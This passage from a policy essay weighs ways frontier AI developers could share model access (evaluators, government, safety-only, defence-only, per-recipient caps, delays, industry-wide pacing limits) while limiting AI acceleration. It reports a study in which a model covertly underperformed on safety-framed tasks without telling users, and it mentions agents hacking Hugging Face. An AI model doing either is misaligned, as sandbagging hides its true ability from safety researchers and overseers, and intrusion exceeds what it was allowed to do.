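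Governments should still have access, since only they can compel a company to act. But the officials who test a model should be separate from those who would like to use it, and nobody should get early access alone. For instance, a legislature's own experts could see the same test results. Chan and colleagues suggest buying AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches of government, publishing key information about the AI systems a government uses, and requiring those systems to follow the law.

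They also want citizens and civil society to get timely access to AI that can detect, document and contest unlawful uses of AI. Giving these groups access may speed up AI development less than giving it to any other proposed recipient. A newspaper or a civil liberties group has few chips and wants help reading documents, not training models. It would lose little if a filter blocked the model from helping with frontier AI development.

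### Access only for safety research or defence

Another approach is to choose recipients by what they want to do. The earlier example, in which safety researchers did nine months of work in the six months before a dangerous ability arrived, assumed that all of them had the model. Suppose instead that half work for the developer and half work at universities and nonprofits, and that the two groups would do equal amounts of work without the model. If only the developer has the model, its safety researchers do nine months of work in the six months and the outsiders do six, for a total of 15. If the outsiders get it too, the total is 18, which is 20% more. The dangerous ability arrives no sooner if the outsiders use the model only for safety.

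But that condition is hard to enforce. Someone who studies why a model makes mistakes will often learn how to make it better. A method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it a more useful product. A rival could assign its researchers to such work and truthfully call it safety research. The developer could insist that recipients publish their results, but this would spread the useful parts further.

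Safety researchers may also get worse help than everyone else. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when coding work was framed as safety research, against about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. The model did not disclose this underperformance to users. A nonprofit with safety-only access might therefore conclude that an idea had failed when the model had underperformed.

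Developers and governments could favour safety research in other ways. Chan and colleagues suggest using tax incentives, allocations of computing power and prizes if existing incentives fall short. Computing power may matter more than access for researchers who are already short of chips.

Access for defence is easier to separate from AI research. A hospital's security team wants to find holes in the hospital's network, and a vaccine developer wants to understand a virus. Neither needs help building frontier models. These groups can get a model's full help with hacking or biology while a filter withholds its help with AI development, and blocking an occasional harmless request does them little harm. But a team that has the model's full hacking ability can attack as well as defend. This design spreads little of the acceleration in AI development but a fair amount of other risk, so the developer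 still has to vet recipients carefully.

### A cap on each recipient's research

A developer could instead let everyone in but limit how much research each recipient can run. This is appealing because recipients differ enormously in size. In the worked example, the rival has 1 unit of labour of its own, and unlimited access adds 9 more, which makes it 3.16 times as fast. If the developer sells each recipient at most 1 unit, the rival's labour only doubles, so under the square-root rule it gets 1.41 times as fast. It ends up about 10 months behind the leader, compared with 13 months with no access and 5 with full access. The university laboratory needs only 0.9 units for its tenfold rise in labour, so the cap doesn't affect it.

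A cap of $5 million a year per organisation would let 33 researchers use as much AI as the median researcher at OpenAI, enough for most university groups. A rival with 1,000 researchers would have $20 per researcher per working day.

The cap also restricts customers who do no AI research. A bank with 2,000 programmers who each use $20 of AI a day would spend $10 million a year and hit the limit by July. The developer could cap only AI research, but it would then have to recognise AI research, and the difficulty of doing that is also what makes filters imprecise. Similarly, Jackson asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how governments can tell routine AI development from true self-improvement.

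Rivals can also get around the cap. A rival that opened nine accounts under different names would get all 9 units and return to 3.16 times its old speed. If several developers sold similar models, it could exceed the cap without lying. Buying 1 unit from each of five sellers would make it 2.45 times as fast as before.

A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive over time. If the amount of AI work a company gets from the same chips doubles every 4.5 months, a fixed allowance of computing power provides over six times as much labour a year later. The rival in the example would then be 2.7 times as fast instead of 1.41 times. To prevent this, a developer would have to keep cutting the allowance, and its customers would notice getting less computing power every quarter for the same price.

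### Sharing after a delay

Delaying access is the simplest of these designs, and companies already do a mild form of this whenever they use a model internally before releasing it. A longer delay gives evaluators more time and keeps the newest model away from rivals. How well this limits the spread of acceleration depends on how much an older model can still speed up AI research.

Suppose again that the newest model adds 9 units of labour to the rival in the worked example, and that AI labour doubles every 4.5 months. A model 4.5 months old then adds half as much. If AI were improving ten times as fast, AI labour would double about every two weeks.

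| Age of the model the rival gets | Rival's speed-up at the ordinary pace | Rival's speed-up if AI improves ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| New | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 3 months | 2.6 times | 1.04 times |
| 6 months | 2.1 times | none |
| 12 months | 1.6 times | none |

At the ordinary pace, a six-month delay removes only about half of the rival's gain. If AI improves ten times as fast, the delay removes all of it, but it also leaves the leader alone with its newest models, which sharing was meant to prevent. If officials tested a six-month-old model, it would be five years of ordinary progress behind the company's newest.

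A fixed delay withholds too little when progress is slow and too much when it is fast. A developer could instead release each model once it had a clearly better one in-house. An evaluator with access to the developer's newest models would have to verify this. It makes more sense to delay access for companies that would build with a model, but not for the people who oversee it.

### If everyone had to keep to the same pace

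All of these designs try to limit the speed of AI development by limiting what recipients get. If that speed were limited directly, it would matter much less who had the model.

In the worked example, the leader's research speed is 7.07 and the rival's is 1 without access or 3.16 with it. Suppose a rule holds both companies to a speed of 3. The rival still trails permanently at 1 without access, but with access it reaches the limit and can draw level. The companies' combined speed is then 6, below the 8.07 they would reach with no sharing and no limit, and the frontier moves less than half as fast. The leader could sell access to its rival without speeding up the frontier, and couldn't use its own model to pull further ahead.

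A shared limit also makes close competition less dangerous. In the racing models, a company skips safety work because the time saved lets it overtake a rival. Under a limit, saving that time would give it little advantage, if the limit were tight enough that companies could reach it even with full safety precautions.

Many of the people who would have to obey such a limit support the idea. On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement that Clark described. One early version had 1,171 signatures. Nolan (2026) reported a higher number on July 29 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison counted 1,324. The signatories include Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon.

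The signatories write that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of AI developing faster than people can understand or control it. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. They admit that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

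The signatories want the US government to help build mechanisms for slowing AI development, but they haven't committed to using them. Their statement also doesn't mention sharing models. OpenAI was similarly careful in its company statement, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It said that acceleration may "at some point in the future" be so high that the world will need to pace AI, and that it hoped to contribute to the tools for doing so. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, went a little further, writing beside the signatures that he would like companies to start designing these mechanisms before the government gets involved.

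Companies can pause briefly without any such mechanism. OpenAI paused its model training after its agents hacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But a pause by one company after an accident is very different from a limit that all companies keep for years.

The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* objects that "pacing" is a vague term that could cover many policies, and warns against slowing AI lightly, because it might bring cures and economic growth. The vagueness is a problem because a limit has to apply to something measurable. Chan and colleagues suggest limits on how much AI's abilities may increase in a given period. A regulator could base such a limit on an index like Epoch AI's, but companies could then deliberately score low or improve in ways the index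 misses.

Chan and colleagues therefore also propose preparing tools to verify agreements, closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, and ways to pause particular research workloads there. Each of these requires inspectors with good access. The evaluators and auditors whose access speeds up AI development the least would be useful first for showing how fast companies are moving and later for checking that they keep to a limit. Until such a limit exists, developers have to choose among access designs that each have drawbacks.

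### The designs compared

The table assumes that no shared limit is in force.

| Design | What it spreads | What it withholds | Speed it spreads | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Test results and warnings | The model's labour, and often the evidence | Almost none | The company can refuse or redact, and nobody has to act on the findings |
| Embedded auditors | A continuous view of internal research | The same | Almost none, and may slow the leader | Auditors grow too close to the company or take its secrets to a rival |
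| Early access for a government | Time to prepare | Access for everyone else | Little, unless the government builds AI itself | Officials miss internal models, favour one company or misuse the model |
| Safety research only | Labour for safety work | Help with other AI research | Little to moderate | Safety and capabilities research overlap, and the model may do worse work on safety |
| Defence only | Help with security or medicine | Help with AI development | Little | A defender can use the same skills to attack |
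| Cap on each recipient | Nearly full help for small users | Most of the help a rival would want | Moderate, and rising as models improve | Rivals use several accounts or sellers, and large ordinary customers hit the limit |
| Delayed sharing | Older models for everyone | The newest model | Moderate at the ordinary pace, almost none in a rapid acceleration | Outsiders see only outdated models when they most need to see the newest |
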